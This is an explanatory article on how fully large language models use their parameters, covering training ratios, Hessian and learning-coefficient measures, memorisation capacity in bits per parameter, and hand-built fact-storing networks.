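# How much of their parameters large models use, and what spare capacity does for learning new behaviours

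## Parameters, circuits and training

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. It receives a passage split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. The program's code is short, and almost everything the model can do depends on a long list of numbers called parameters, or weights. Training sets these numbers, and they normally stay fixed once people start using the model. Models for phones have a few hundred million parameters, and the largest model in Meta's Llama 3 family has 405 billion (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

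Researchers disagree about how many of its parameters a large model needs. This matters in practice because developers usually train a finished model further, for example to follow instructions or to write an unfamiliar programming language. The model has to store what it learns in the same parameters.

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) reports that Apple's larger on-device model has 20 billion parameters and uses 1 to 4 billion of them at a time. Such a model, called a mixture of experts, picks a few blocks of weights to run and leaves the others in storage. Those other blocks are idle by design, and only temporarily. The dispute over how many parameters models use is about weights that take part in the computation but may contribute nothing.

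### Inside a transformer

The Alignment Forum post *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021) treats the whole network as one mathematical function with two inputs, the text *x* and the parameters *θ*. Training changes *θ*, which then stays fixed while the model is used on different texts *x*.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete small transformer in ten lines of code, short enough for a reader to follow a single token from start to finish.

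The model first uses the token to look up a row in a table of weights, the embedding matrix. The row is a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers, and it starts the residual stream, a running total kept for each position in the text. Each layer multiplies the total by weight matrices, computes something from the result and adds the outcome back to the total. A weight matrix is a grid in which each entry sets how strongly one incoming number counts towards one outgoing number. Nearly all of a model's parameters are entries in such grids.

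Attention heads, which make up the first half of each layer, move information between positions. A head uses three matrices to turn the stream at each position into a query, a key and a value, each a shorter list of numbers. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that and all earlier positions, then blends the values, weighting each by how well its key matches the query. A fourth matrix converts the blend back to the width of the stream.

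The second half of the layer consists of neurons, which process each position separately. One matrix expands the stream into a longer list, and each entry is a neuron. A nonlinear function then passes large positive entries through and reduces negative ones to nearly zero, so a neuron is active only when the stream contains the pattern that its incoming weights pick out. A second matrix adds each active neuron's contribution to the stream. After the final layer, another matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

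In a model with a stream 4,096 numbers wide and four times as many neurons per layer, each layer has about 67 million weights in its attention matrices and about 134 million in its neuron matrices. Thirty-two such layers have 6.4 billion weights in total. The tables that convert tokens to numbers and back add a few hundred million, depending on the size of the vocabulary.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the stream. For example, a multilingual model probably has a formula of the form "add 0.3 of the first number in the stream, subtract 0.1 of the second, and so on" whose total is high for Spanish text and low for everything else. That formula is the direction for the feature "this passage is in Spanish". A direction need not match any single neuron, and a network can hold more of these directions than its stream has dimensions, which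 is called superposition.

A circuit, or mechanism, is a set of weights that together carry out one identifiable computation. One well-known circuit completes repeated names. Suppose an article mentions Marta Kowalska, and "Marta" appears again some paragraphs later. For simplicity, suppose also that each name is one token. A head in an early layer has already copied into each position the identity of the token before it, so the position of "Kowalska" carries the information that "Marta" preceded it. At the second "Marta", a head in a later layer matches the current token against that information, attends to "Kowalska", and raises the score of "Kowalska" as the next token. The circuit consists of the weights in both heads that carry out these steps. It works on names that never appeared in training because it stores the procedure rather than the names.

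### How training sets the weights

Training begins with random weights and a measure of error called the loss. For each token of real text, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one gives zero. Marek and colleagues trained small models until they reached 3.2 nats on English text, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 4 percent for the correct token. That is poor by commercial standards but far better than guessing among thousands of tokens.

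Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The computer runs a batch of text through the network and works out, for every weight separately, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. This slope is the gradient. Each weight then moves a little way downhill:

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope)

The learning rate sets the size of each step. In most of the experiments by Marek and colleagues, a batch holds 256 passages of 256 tokens, or about 65,000 tokens, so a run on 100 billion tokens takes roughly 1.5 million steps. Features and circuits form during these steps because they lower the loss. No step assigns a function to a particular weight or keeps any weights in reserve, and researchers can only find out after training how many weights matter.

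Developers do this in two stages, which Springer, Goyal and colleagues call the standard pattern in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). Pretraining on an enormous, mixed body of text gives the model its general knowledge. Fine-tuning usually follows. It trains the same weights further on a smaller and narrower dataset, such as questions with good answers, so that the model responds to requests instead of merely continuing a document. The two stages differ greatly in scale. In one test, Marek and colleagues pretrained a model of 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of general web text, then fine-tuned it with several passes over 10 million tokens of mathematics, a dataset three thousand times smaller.

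### Tokens per parameter

How hard has pretraining pressed a given set of weights? A rough guide is the number of training tokens divided by the number of parameters. The usual reference point is about 20, and it comes from a question about budgets. The computing cost of training grows with model size times the amount of text, so for a fixed budget a developer can have a bigger model or more text, but not both. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of between 70 million and 16 billion parameters to find the best split. One of their three methods fitted the final loss with a formula in the number of parameters *N* and the number of tokens *D*:

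L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

*E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The *N* term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the *D* term is the loss added by training on too little text. All three methods led to about the same conclusion, that the amount of text should double whenever model size doubles. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It beat Gopher, a model four times larger trained with the same amount of computing power.

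The best ratio of training tokens to parameters varies with the dataset, and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) puts it at 10 to 12, rather than 20, for two newer datasets. In remarks quoted in The Decoder's *Current LLMs "undertrained by a factor of maybe 100-1000X or more"*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, pointed out in 2024 that the rule gives the way to reach a given loss with the least compute, but does not show how far a model of fixed size can keep improving. In the formula, more text keeps shrinking the *D* term but leaves the *N* term unchanged, so a small model improves ever more slowly towards a limit set by its size.

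Developers have gone a long way towards that limit, for commercial reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a small model is cheap to run, so a company that expects millions of users will spend extra on training to get one. Researchers call this overtraining, though they don't mean that it is a mistake. Meta (2024) trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. The budget rule would have suggested about 200 billion tokens.

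Smaller models are trained on many more tokens per parameter. Marek and colleagues put the top of the range at 60,000, citing among other sources the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), whose smallest model has 0.6 billion parameters. Two Liquid AI models have since exceeded that ratio, based on the parameter and token counts in their 2026 announcements, *LFM2.5-350M* and *LFM2.5-230M*. They are hybrids rather than plain transformers. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a design that replaces most of the attention with a simpler operation on neighbouring tokens.

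| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Source of the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 | *Agentic Large Language Models* |
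| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | Meta |
| LFM2.5-350M | 350 million | 28 trillion | 80,000 | Liquid AI |
| LFM2.5-230M | 230 million | 19 trillion | 82,600 | Liquid AI |

The extreme ratios of training tokens to parameters are not isolated cases. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) lists the ratios for 257 pretrained models. Excluding mixture-of-experts models, the median is about 6,800 tokens per parameter for models below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 between 10 and 100 billion. The typical large model has therefore been trained on far less text per parameter than the typical small one, so any answer about how full language models are must include which models it covers.

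### Idle weights or busy ones

One intuition is that most of a large model must be idle, because networks are far larger than their tasks need. *Neural Net Sparsity*, an overview on the website gwern.net, says neural networks have "orders of magnitude more parameters than necessary" for the problems they solve, and points to how well compression works. Engineers delete weights (pruning), store each weight with fewer bits (quantisation), or train a small network with the help of a large one (distillation), and the compressed model often performs about as well as the original. *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization* cites pruning experiments going back to 1989, in which researchers removed most of the parameters from trained networks without significantly reducing performance.

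Much of that early work, though, used networks that sorted images into a fixed set of classes. A network can more or less master such a task, and once it recognises nearly every handwritten digit, extra weights add little to its accuracy.

Text is different, and it leads to the opposing intuition that no parameter should stay idle for long. A model that has mastered grammar can still get better at arithmetic, chess notation or the plots of minor novels, and a leftover weight can always help to memorise one more date or street address. Each of these lowers the loss slightly, and gradient descent follows any slope that lowers the loss.

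Meta's experience with Llama 3 lends this some support. The 8-billion-parameter model was still improving at 15 trillion tokens, and its gains were log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in text gave about the same improvement. Evidently there was still more to learn from the text. But the model also still had room to learn it, so the result can't show that every weight was in use. The reasoning also has a gap, because gradient descent starts using a weight only if a small change to its current value lowers the loss. A useful circuit may need hundreds of weights to change together before it helps at all, and then there may be no slope to follow, however much remains to be learned.

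The two intuitions might each be right about different models. A parameter can hold only a few bits of information. Marek and colleagues argue that small models trained for a very long time approach the most they can store, while large models trained on less text per parameter keep spare capacity, meaning room to learn something new without getting worse at what they already do. By that argument, GPT-3, with fewer than 2 training tokens per parameter, would have spare capacity, and a phone model with 80,000 would have little.

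How much of its capacity a large model already uses matters when someone tries to teach it something new. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 with about 1 billion parameters to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. A model can build a skill like this from free weights, which no other ability depends on. It can also build the skill from existing parts, perhaps by connecting circuits that already match brackets and track variable names in other programming languages. Or it can take over weights that other abilities rely on, and get worse at those. If large models leave most of their weights unused, new behaviours should be easy to add. If they use nearly all of them, any part of a new behaviour that the model can't assemble from what it already has will weaken another ability.

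## What it means for a parameter to be used

Someone who claims that a model uses only a tenth of its weights could mean at least five different things. A model with three weights is enough to separate them:

y = (a + b)·x₁ + c·x₂

Let a = b = 1 and c = 0.5. The input x₁ is 1 or −1 at random. The input x₂ is 0 on 999 occasions out of 1,000, and on the remaining one it is also 1 or −1 at random. The correct answer is always 2x₁ + 0.5x₂, so the model makes no mistakes. If the loss is the average squared error, then other settings of the weights give

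loss = (a + b − 2)² + 0.001 × (c − 0.5)²

| Test of whether a weight is used | Result for b | Result for c |
|---|---|---|
| It affects the output on this input | Yes, on every input | On one input in 1,000 |
| It affects the output on some input | Yes | Yes |
| Deleting it raises the loss | Yes, from 0 to 1 | Yes, from 0 to 0.00025 |
| Deleting it and retuning the other weights still raises the loss | No | Yes, from 0 to 0.00025 |
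| It stores information that could not be held in fewer bits | No | Yes, but only a few bits |

Deleting b halves the first term, which makes the model wrong on every input, but raising a from 1 to 2 repairs the damage completely. A test that deletes b without retuning a would therefore miss that b is redundant. The same is true of a, but the model needs one of the two to compute the first term. Adding up the results of testing each weight separately can therefore give the wrong total, as it does here by counting two spare weights when there is only one.

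The weight c is idle on 99.9 percent of inputs. It would probably stay idle throughout a sample of a few hundred inputs, and deleting it raises the average loss so little that measurement noise might hide the change. But adjusting a or b cannot make up for its loss, because x₁ carries no information about x₂. A language model probably has many weights like this. Those that matter only for Verilog would be idle on nearly every web page, but the model would still need them to write Verilog.

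A weight that can't be deleted may still need only a small part of its storage. Suppose the computer keeps each weight in 16 bits, and an error in either term may add at most 0.0001 to the loss. The sum a + b must then be right to within 0.01, while c can be off by about 0.3, so c needs about five fewer bits than the sum. The weights a and b take up 32 bits to hold that sum, which would fit in far fewer. The number of bits needed always depends on how much extra loss one accepts. If a loss of 0.00025 is acceptable, c needs no bits, because it can be set to zero.

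In a real network, a weight can also affect the output and do only harm. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series by Anthropic researchers, gives an example. The researchers multiplied together the matrices of a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, which gave "virtual" weights that connect each token directly to each possible next token. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever this weight changes the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Such cases are hard to find because a virtual weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others. The researchers measured a random sample of virtual weights over a billion tokens to establish which effect was larger.

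### Flat directions and the Hessian

In the three-weight model, raising a and lowering b by the same amount is a flat direction, meaning that it leaves every output unchanged. Following it until b reaches zero gives a = 2, the same result as deleting b and retuning a. The model therefore has one more adjustable number than its task requires, but a search for unused weights would find none, because all three are in use. Spare capacity in a large network could likewise be spread over millions of weights that all appear to be used.

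Researchers usually look for flat directions with the Hessian, a table of second derivatives. Each entry gives how quickly the slope of the loss along one weight changes as another weight changes. For the three-weight model it is:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **b** | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |

The eigenvalues of this table are the curvatures of the loss along three perpendicular directions. They are 4 for raising a and b together, 0.002 for changing c, and 0 for raising one of a and b while lowering the other. The rank is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, here 2. At a minimum of the loss, a small step of length *t* along a direction with curvature *h* raises the loss by about ½*ht*².

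Some of the rank deficiency comes from the network's design. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann derived exact formulas for the rank in deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in a row. Only the product of the matrices affects the output, so many combinations of weights compute the same function, whatever the training data.

Flat directions are easy to demonstrate in small networks. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, trained a network of 2,181 weights to classify 1,000 points arranged in a spiral. They then moved the weights by half the length of the weight vector within the 500 flattest directions, and the network still gave every point the same label. A step about a hundred times smaller within the three most curved directions substantially changed the boundary between the classes.

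The Hessian of a model with 70 billion weights would have about 5 × 10²¹ entries, too many to store. Researchers instead measure how it acts on chosen directions. They nudge all the weights slightly along a direction, then the opposite way, and compare the two gradients. A few rounds of measurements give a rough picture of how the eigenvalues are distributed. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, used this method on language models of up to 100 billion parameters.

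In *HessFormer*, Granziol (2025) had earlier run up to ten rounds on a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. About one direction in ten billion, or a handful in the whole model, had strong curvature, and nearly all the rest fell in a peak close to zero. This is weaker evidence for idle parameters than it looks, because the peak appeared at about 0.01 on one dataset and about 0.000001 on another, and the method could not show whether the true values were zero or merely small.

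Granziol considers the difference less important in practice, because compressing a very flat direction raises the loss only slightly. But these small increases add up. If all 70 billion directions had a curvature of one millionth, a step of 0.01 along each would raise the loss by ½ × 70 billion × 0.000001 × 0.0001 = 3.5 nats, enough to ruin a language model.

The measurements also showed large negative curvature in some directions, meaning that the loss bends downwards along them. The model was therefore not at a minimum for the text in the test, although counting flat directions normally assumes that it is. For a 12-billion-parameter model from the openly released Pythia family, Granziol found that the negative values disappeared with a larger sample of the model's own training data, but large ones remained on other text.

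### Effective dimensionality

Real networks rarely have a clear line between curved and flat, so some researchers replace the rank with a graded count. Maddox and colleagues use a formula from the early 1990s called effective dimensionality, which adds up a contribution from every eigenvalue *hᵢ*:

N = Σ *hᵢ* / (*hᵢ* + *z*)

A direction with curvature far above the cut-off *z* adds nearly 1 to *N*, and a direction far below it adds nearly 0. The formula comes from statistics, where *N* estimates how many directions the training data determines. For the three-weight model, *N* is 1.0 with a cut-off of 0.1 and 1.95 with a cut-off of 0.0001. So whether c counts as used depends on the choice of *z*, even though the model needs c to get its rare inputs right.

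Maddox and colleagues applied the formula to networks that sort small photographs into 100 classes. Once the networks were wide enough to fit their training images almost perfectly, wider ones had lower effective dimensionality and made better predictions on new images. If effective dimensionality is taken literally as the number of parameters in use, adding parameters reduced that number, which would suggest that most parameters in very large networks are idle.

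The calculation has a serious weakness. It used only about 100 of the largest eigenvalues, while the networks in one experiment had roughly 100,000 to 1.6 million weights. Each eigenvalue contributes at most 1, so the result could not be much above 100, however many directions the network used. A hundred directions also seem too few to tell 100 kinds of photograph apart with good accuracy.

Maddox and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the small eigenvalues biases the estimate, but expect their contribution to be negligible. Whether it is negligible depends on how small they are. In a network with 1.6 million weights, if each omitted eigenvalue were one thousandth of *z*, together they would add about 1,600 to the count, sixteen times the most that 100 eigenvalues can add.

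As a check, Maddox and colleagues computed every eigenvalue for networks of up to 6,000 weights that separated two spirals of points, and the count again fell with width. The trend may well be real, but separating two spirals is an easy task, so the check can't show how many directions a harder one takes up. Effective dimensionality also predicted performance on new images fairly well, and its correlation with test loss was 0.88 in one set of networks. But a measure based on the size of the weights, which doesn't count parameters in use, reached 0.96 in the same set, so a high correlation doesn't show that effective dimensionality counts them.

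For language models, it is unclear which eigenvalues are small enough to leave out of the count. *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026) reports eigenvalues for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics. They decline gradually, roughly following a power law, with no obvious gap between large and small values, and rounding errors may distort the smallest. The calculation also set all interactions between layers to zero. Granziol and Juarev found that approximations of this type can produce errors as large as the quantity they estimate, so the shape of the decline is uncertain too.

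Effective dimensionality can also change while the network's behaviour stays the same. In many networks, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves every output unchanged but alters the curvatures. Maddox and colleagues therefore compare only models with the same parameterisation.

### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, replaces curvature with volume. Start from a network's trained weights and consider all nearby settings whose loss is less than *ε* above the minimum. As *ε* shrinks, the volume *V* of this region shrinks too, and the learning coefficient *λ* describes how fast:

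V(*ε*) ∝ *ε*^*λ*

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a high *λ* means few nearby parameter settings work about as well, and small changes are more likely to raise the loss. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) also interprets *λ* as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. Unlike effective dimensionality, *λ* doesn't change when someone rewrites the same network in different units.

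For the loss w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss below *ε* form a disc of radius √*ε* and area π*ε*, so *λ* = 1. With *d* weights that each curve the loss in this way, the volume shrinks as *ε*^(*d*/2). Each fully determined weight therefore adds ½ to *λ*, and 2*λ* counts the used parameters. The three-weight model also has *λ* = 1, because the loss restricts a + b and c but leaves the difference between a and b free. Volume and curvature therefore both give a count of two used parameters for this model.

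Counting used parameters by curvature can give a different answer from checking whether changing them raises the loss. Consider a model that multiplies its input by one weight, a, and then another, b, when the correct answer is always zero. The loss is proportional to (ab)², and the entries of its Hessian are proportional to 2b², 2a² and 4ab. These are all zero at a = b = 0, so a count by curvature finds no used parameters there. Yet when both weights move away from zero together, the loss rises as the fourth power of the distance.

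For the volume, consider all values of a and b between −1 and 1. The region where (ab)² is below *ε* is a cross along the two axes, with area

4√*ε* × (1 + ½ ln(1/*ε*))

The logarithm changes slowly, so the shrinkage comes mainly from √*ε*, which gives *λ* = ½. Cutting *ε* from 0.0001 to 0.000001 shrinks the disc a hundredfold and the cross only about sevenfold. Lin quotes a general rule for losses that are products of powers. In simple cases like this one, *λ* equals 1 divided by the largest exponent, which for a²b² is also ½. Doubling *λ* gives one used parameter out of two, which makes sense because when either weight is zero, the output is zero whatever value the other takes.

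A direction with zero curvature is therefore not necessarily free. *λ* is at least half the Hessian's rank, and each direction with zero curvature can add up to ¼ more, because the loss near a minimum can rise along it as fast as the fourth power of the distance. If a model with 7 billion weights had a Hessian of rank 1 billion, the count of used parameters, 2*λ*, could be anywhere from 1 billion to 4 billion. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* criticises singular learning theory but still calls it a valuable correction to the older account in which Hessian eigenvalues fully control learning.

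Counting every parameter in full can overstate a model's complexity. Standard formulas for comparing statistical models assign a complexity of *d*/2 to a model with *d* parameters. In *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, Rao finds that for a regression whose matrix has rank *r*, the true value is only *r*/2, however many parameters the matrix has.

The learning coefficient also has a limitation, because its definition concerns vanishingly small values of *ε*. The weight c adds a full ½ to *λ* even though it matters on only one input in a thousand. The rarity of those inputs changes the size of the low-loss region, but not the exponent. A learning coefficient can therefore show that a parameter has an effect without showing that the effect is large.

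Measuring *λ* in a large network is harder still. Lau and colleagues estimate it by letting the weights wander at random near their trained values, with a pull back towards the start, and recording how much the loss rises on average. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tested such estimates on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Their theory predicts the number of bits each weight needs if the loss is to rise by no more than *ε*:

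bits per weight ≈ (*λ*/*d*) × log₂(1/*ε*)

They rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5 nats. Over a large part of training, the number of distinct values each weight needed rose almost linearly with the estimated *λ*. In most of the models, the estimate also rose steadily during training, which fits Marek and colleagues' argument that longer training fills more of a model's capacity.

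The estimates of *λ* are useful for comparing stages in one model's training, but their absolute values can't give the fraction of its parameters in use. They came out in the hundreds for models with anywhere from millions to billions of parameters. If *λ* were 500 for the largest of them, the formula would put the whole model's contents at about 5,000 bits for a tolerance of 0.001 nats. That is about 600 characters of plain text, far less than such a model can recite. Urdshals and colleagues themselves call the values unrealistic. Their settings probably explain part of the problem. By their formula, an estimate of 100 means that the random wandering raised the loss by 3.3 nats on average, well outside the region of small *ε* that the definition describes.

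### What each kind of evidence can test

Researchers also look for unused parameters in other ways, such as deleting parameters, splitting the weights into separate mechanisms and measuring how much a model has memorised.

| Evidence | Test it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activity recorded on one text | The weight affects the output on this input | Whether it matters on other inputs |
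| Activity recorded over a large body of text | The weight affects the output on some input | Whether the effect is helpful |
| Ablation, or pruning without further training | Deleting it raises the loss | Whether other weights could take over |
| Pruning followed by further training | Deleting it and retuning the rest still raises the loss | Whether better retuning would have repaired the damage |
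| Decomposition into mechanisms | Groups of weights affect the output on this input, and deleting them raises the loss | Whether the remaining weights could take over |
| Hessian rank and effective dimensionality | Retuning can cancel a change, for small changes only | Whether nearly flat directions matter together |
| Learning coefficient | Retuning can cancel a change, and how many bits the weights need | The true value in a large model |
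| Quantisation | The weights store information that could not be held in fewer bits | Whether a better method of compression would need fewer |
| Measurements of memorised data | The weights store at least a certain number of bits | How many bits hold everything else the model has learned |

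## How many bits a model can store, and how full it is

How full a model is depends on how much information its parameters can hold and how much they hold after training. Researchers have measured the maximum fairly well for small models. It is much harder to measure how much a model holds after training on ordinary text, because such text mixes what the model has to memorise with what it can work out.

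### Measuring capacity with random data

A model that completes "17 + 25 =" correctly may have memorised the sum or learned to add. Random data removes this ambiguity. If a computer picks every token at random, the earlier tokens don't help predict the next one, so a model can beat chance only by memorising.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random data to measure the capacity of small transformers. They built sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. One random token then carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and a sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. After training, they calculated how many bits it would take to write down the same data with the model's help. A token to which the model gives probability *p* needs only log₂(1/*p*) bits, so the saving is:

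bits memorised = 704 × number of sequences − Σ log₂(1/*p*)

The sum runs over every token in the data. If the model gives each correct token a probability of one half, it has memorised 10 of each token's 11 bits.

They then repeated the experiment with more and more sequences. A small dataset fits into the model completely. As the dataset grows, the number of memorised bits grows with it, then levels off at the model's capacity. The models had one to eight layers and 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Their capacity averaged between 3.5 and 3.6 bits per parameter, though individual models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9. One model with 6.86 million parameters held 25.1 million bits, as much as about 36,000 of the random sequences contain.

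Each weight in these models took up 16 bits of storage. When Morris and colleagues repeated the training with 32-bit weights, the average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

The plateau is a lower bound, since gradient descent may miss parameter settings that would store more bits. It also depends on training for long enough. One model memorised fewer bits on the two largest datasets, of 4 and 8 million sequences, than on smaller ones, and Morris and colleagues expect that more training would have raised the totals. They trained for a million steps on batches of 2,048 sequences, so the model saw each sequence in the 8-million dataset only about 256 times.

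### Why the estimates differ

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had estimated a lower figure, about 2 bits per parameter. They trained models on generated biographies of up to 10 million invented people, which gave each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. One person's attributes carry about 47.6 bits, and the name adds a few more. After training, they measured the loss only on the tokens that state a fact, not on filler such as "received mentorship and guidance from". From this loss they calculated the minimum number of bits a model must store to predict the facts that accurately.

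The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, usually in varied wording, the best ones stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. After 100 exposures, the best stored about 1 bit per parameter. Network design made little difference after 1,000 exposures, and even transformers without MLP layers came close to 2 bits.

Part of the difference probably comes from what each experiment counts. The random-token experiment counts every bit by which the model shortens the data. A model trained on biographies must also learn English sentence patterns and recognise names several tokens long, and the weights it uses for this add nothing to the count. Morris and colleagues also trained their models on each sequence more times. Near its plateau, their 6.86-million-parameter model went through each sequence more than 50,000 times.

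Longer training can't be the whole explanation, though. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained tiny transformers on random triples of the form (Paris, capital of, France). They showed the models each fact up to 40,000 times and searched extensively for the best training settings, but still found only 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their larger datasets. They required the model to rank the right answer first for every fact, so partial knowledge of a dataset too large to memorise did not count.

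Basareh and colleagues' main result is that the number of facts a one-layer model could memorise grew exponentially with its width, which seems to contradict any fixed number of bits per parameter. They suggest that large models may hold much more than earlier estimates imply. But the exponential growth gives no reason to expect more storage from the model as a whole, because their vocabulary has one token for every entity, so the embedding table grows along with the facts. Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities. A model of width 19 memorised it with 4,617 weights in its attention and neuron matrices, or about 11 facts per weight, but its embedding table had another 316,000 weights. Each fact carries log₂ 16,640 ≈ 14 bits, so the model stored about 700,000 bits, or 2.2 per parameter once the table is included.

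Simpler networks and other tasks give different numbers of bits per parameter. In *Memory 2*, Liu trained networks to attach random labels to random inputs. A network with one layer of neurons stored 2.4 bits per parameter and a linear one stored 1 bit, and the amount also depended on the choice of nonlinear function. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to transformers that memorise random labels and found about 0.78 bits per parameter.

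| Experiment | What the network memorised | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens, 32-bit weights | 3.8 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens, 16-bit weights | 3.5 |
| Liu | Random labels, one layer of neurons | 2.4 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random triples, larger datasets | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 |
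| Liu | Random labels, linear network | 1 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels, transformer | 0.8 |

In most of these experiments, the number of bits a model can store grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters. But the maximum number of bits per parameter depends on the task, so any estimate of how full a model is does too. A model storing 1.5 bits per parameter would be 43 percent full if the maximum is 3.5 bits, and 75 percent full if it is 2.

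### Writing the weights by hand

Nobody can yet look at a trained network's weights and list the facts in them. Researchers can test whether they understand how networks store facts by writing facts into a network's weights without training it. In 2026, a group of interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute their outputs, made this a public challenge. The network receives two tokens and must return the label that a random table gives for that pair. When the group trained small networks on this task, the number of facts a network could memorise grew roughly in proportion to its number of parameters, apart from a logarithmic factor.

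The group's hand-written solution works by elimination. Each label has a set of neurons, and the sets overlap because there are too few neurons to give every label its own. When a pair belongs to a label, the input weights make all of that label's neurons output exactly zero. Every active neuron lowers the scores of the labels whose sets include it. The correct label has no active neurons, so its score stays at zero, while a wrong label usually has at least one and scores lower.

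At 90 percent accuracy, trained networks held about 9.7 times as many facts as these hand-written networks of the same size. Writing only the input weights by hand and training the output weights reduced the gap to a factor of about 3.5. When every fact had to be correct, the gap between trained and fully hand-written networks widened as the networks grew. The gap was smaller in a different toy task described in *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025), where trained networks stored about 2 bits per parameter and the best hand-built solution stored 1.58.

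Later entries narrowed the gap. One reader adapted a second construction from the challenge, which writes the label into the activity of a single neuron, and estimated that it would beat the published weights. AI agents working for one of the organisers then found hand-written solutions that, in early results, stored about as many facts as trained networks and sometimes slightly more. The organisers now want solutions whose weights also resemble trained ones. In the organisers' first version, every input weight was 1, 0 or −1, whereas the weights of networks trained to their storage limit vary continuously.

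Another reader used the challenge to show that a network trained by gradient descent can learn many fewer facts than it could store. One variant had never learned more than 504 facts in training. When the reader copied in the weights of a slightly different network that had learned 672, the variant reproduced all 672.

Other researchers have built fact-storing layers with mathematical guarantees. They start from a counting argument. If each of *F* questions can have any of *F* answers, there are *F*^*F* possible tables of answers, and identifying one takes *F* log₂ *F* bits. A thousand facts need about 10,000 bits. If each weight stores a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must therefore grow at least as fast as *F* log *F*.

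*Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) reached this growth rate for well-spread answer vectors. Its method gives every answer a short code, fills one weight matrix with random numbers, and solves a system of linear equations for another matrix so that each question produces the code of its answer. A random matrix then expands the code to the full width of the stream. The method needs more weights when the vectors for different answers lie close together, because distinguishing them requires a more precise output from the layer.

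Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, found a version that requires no equation solving:

output(x) = B φ(x), where φ(x) = (Ax) ⊙ (Gx) and B = (1/*F*) Σ vᵢ φ(kᵢ)ᵀ

Here A and G are random matrices, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, kᵢ is the vector for question *i*, and vᵢ is the vector for its answer. Given question *j*, the layer returns a blend of all the stored answers, each weighted by how similar φ(kᵢ) is to φ(kⱼ). The right answer gets a large weight and the others get small ones. With too many facts, the small contributions add up and outweigh the right answer, so the layer's capacity is limited. The basic construction came within a factor of 6 to 10 of trained layers. Inside a transformer, a refined variant that does solve a least-squares problem came within a factor of 3.

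*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) derives an exact limit for the simplest case, a single matrix with *d* rows and *d* columns. The matrix can hold *p* associations as long as *p* log *p* stays below *d*²/2. If the logarithm is natural, a matrix of a million weights (*d* = 1,000) could hold about 46,500 associations. This is 0.72 bits per weight, not far from the 1 bit that Liu measured in a linear network.

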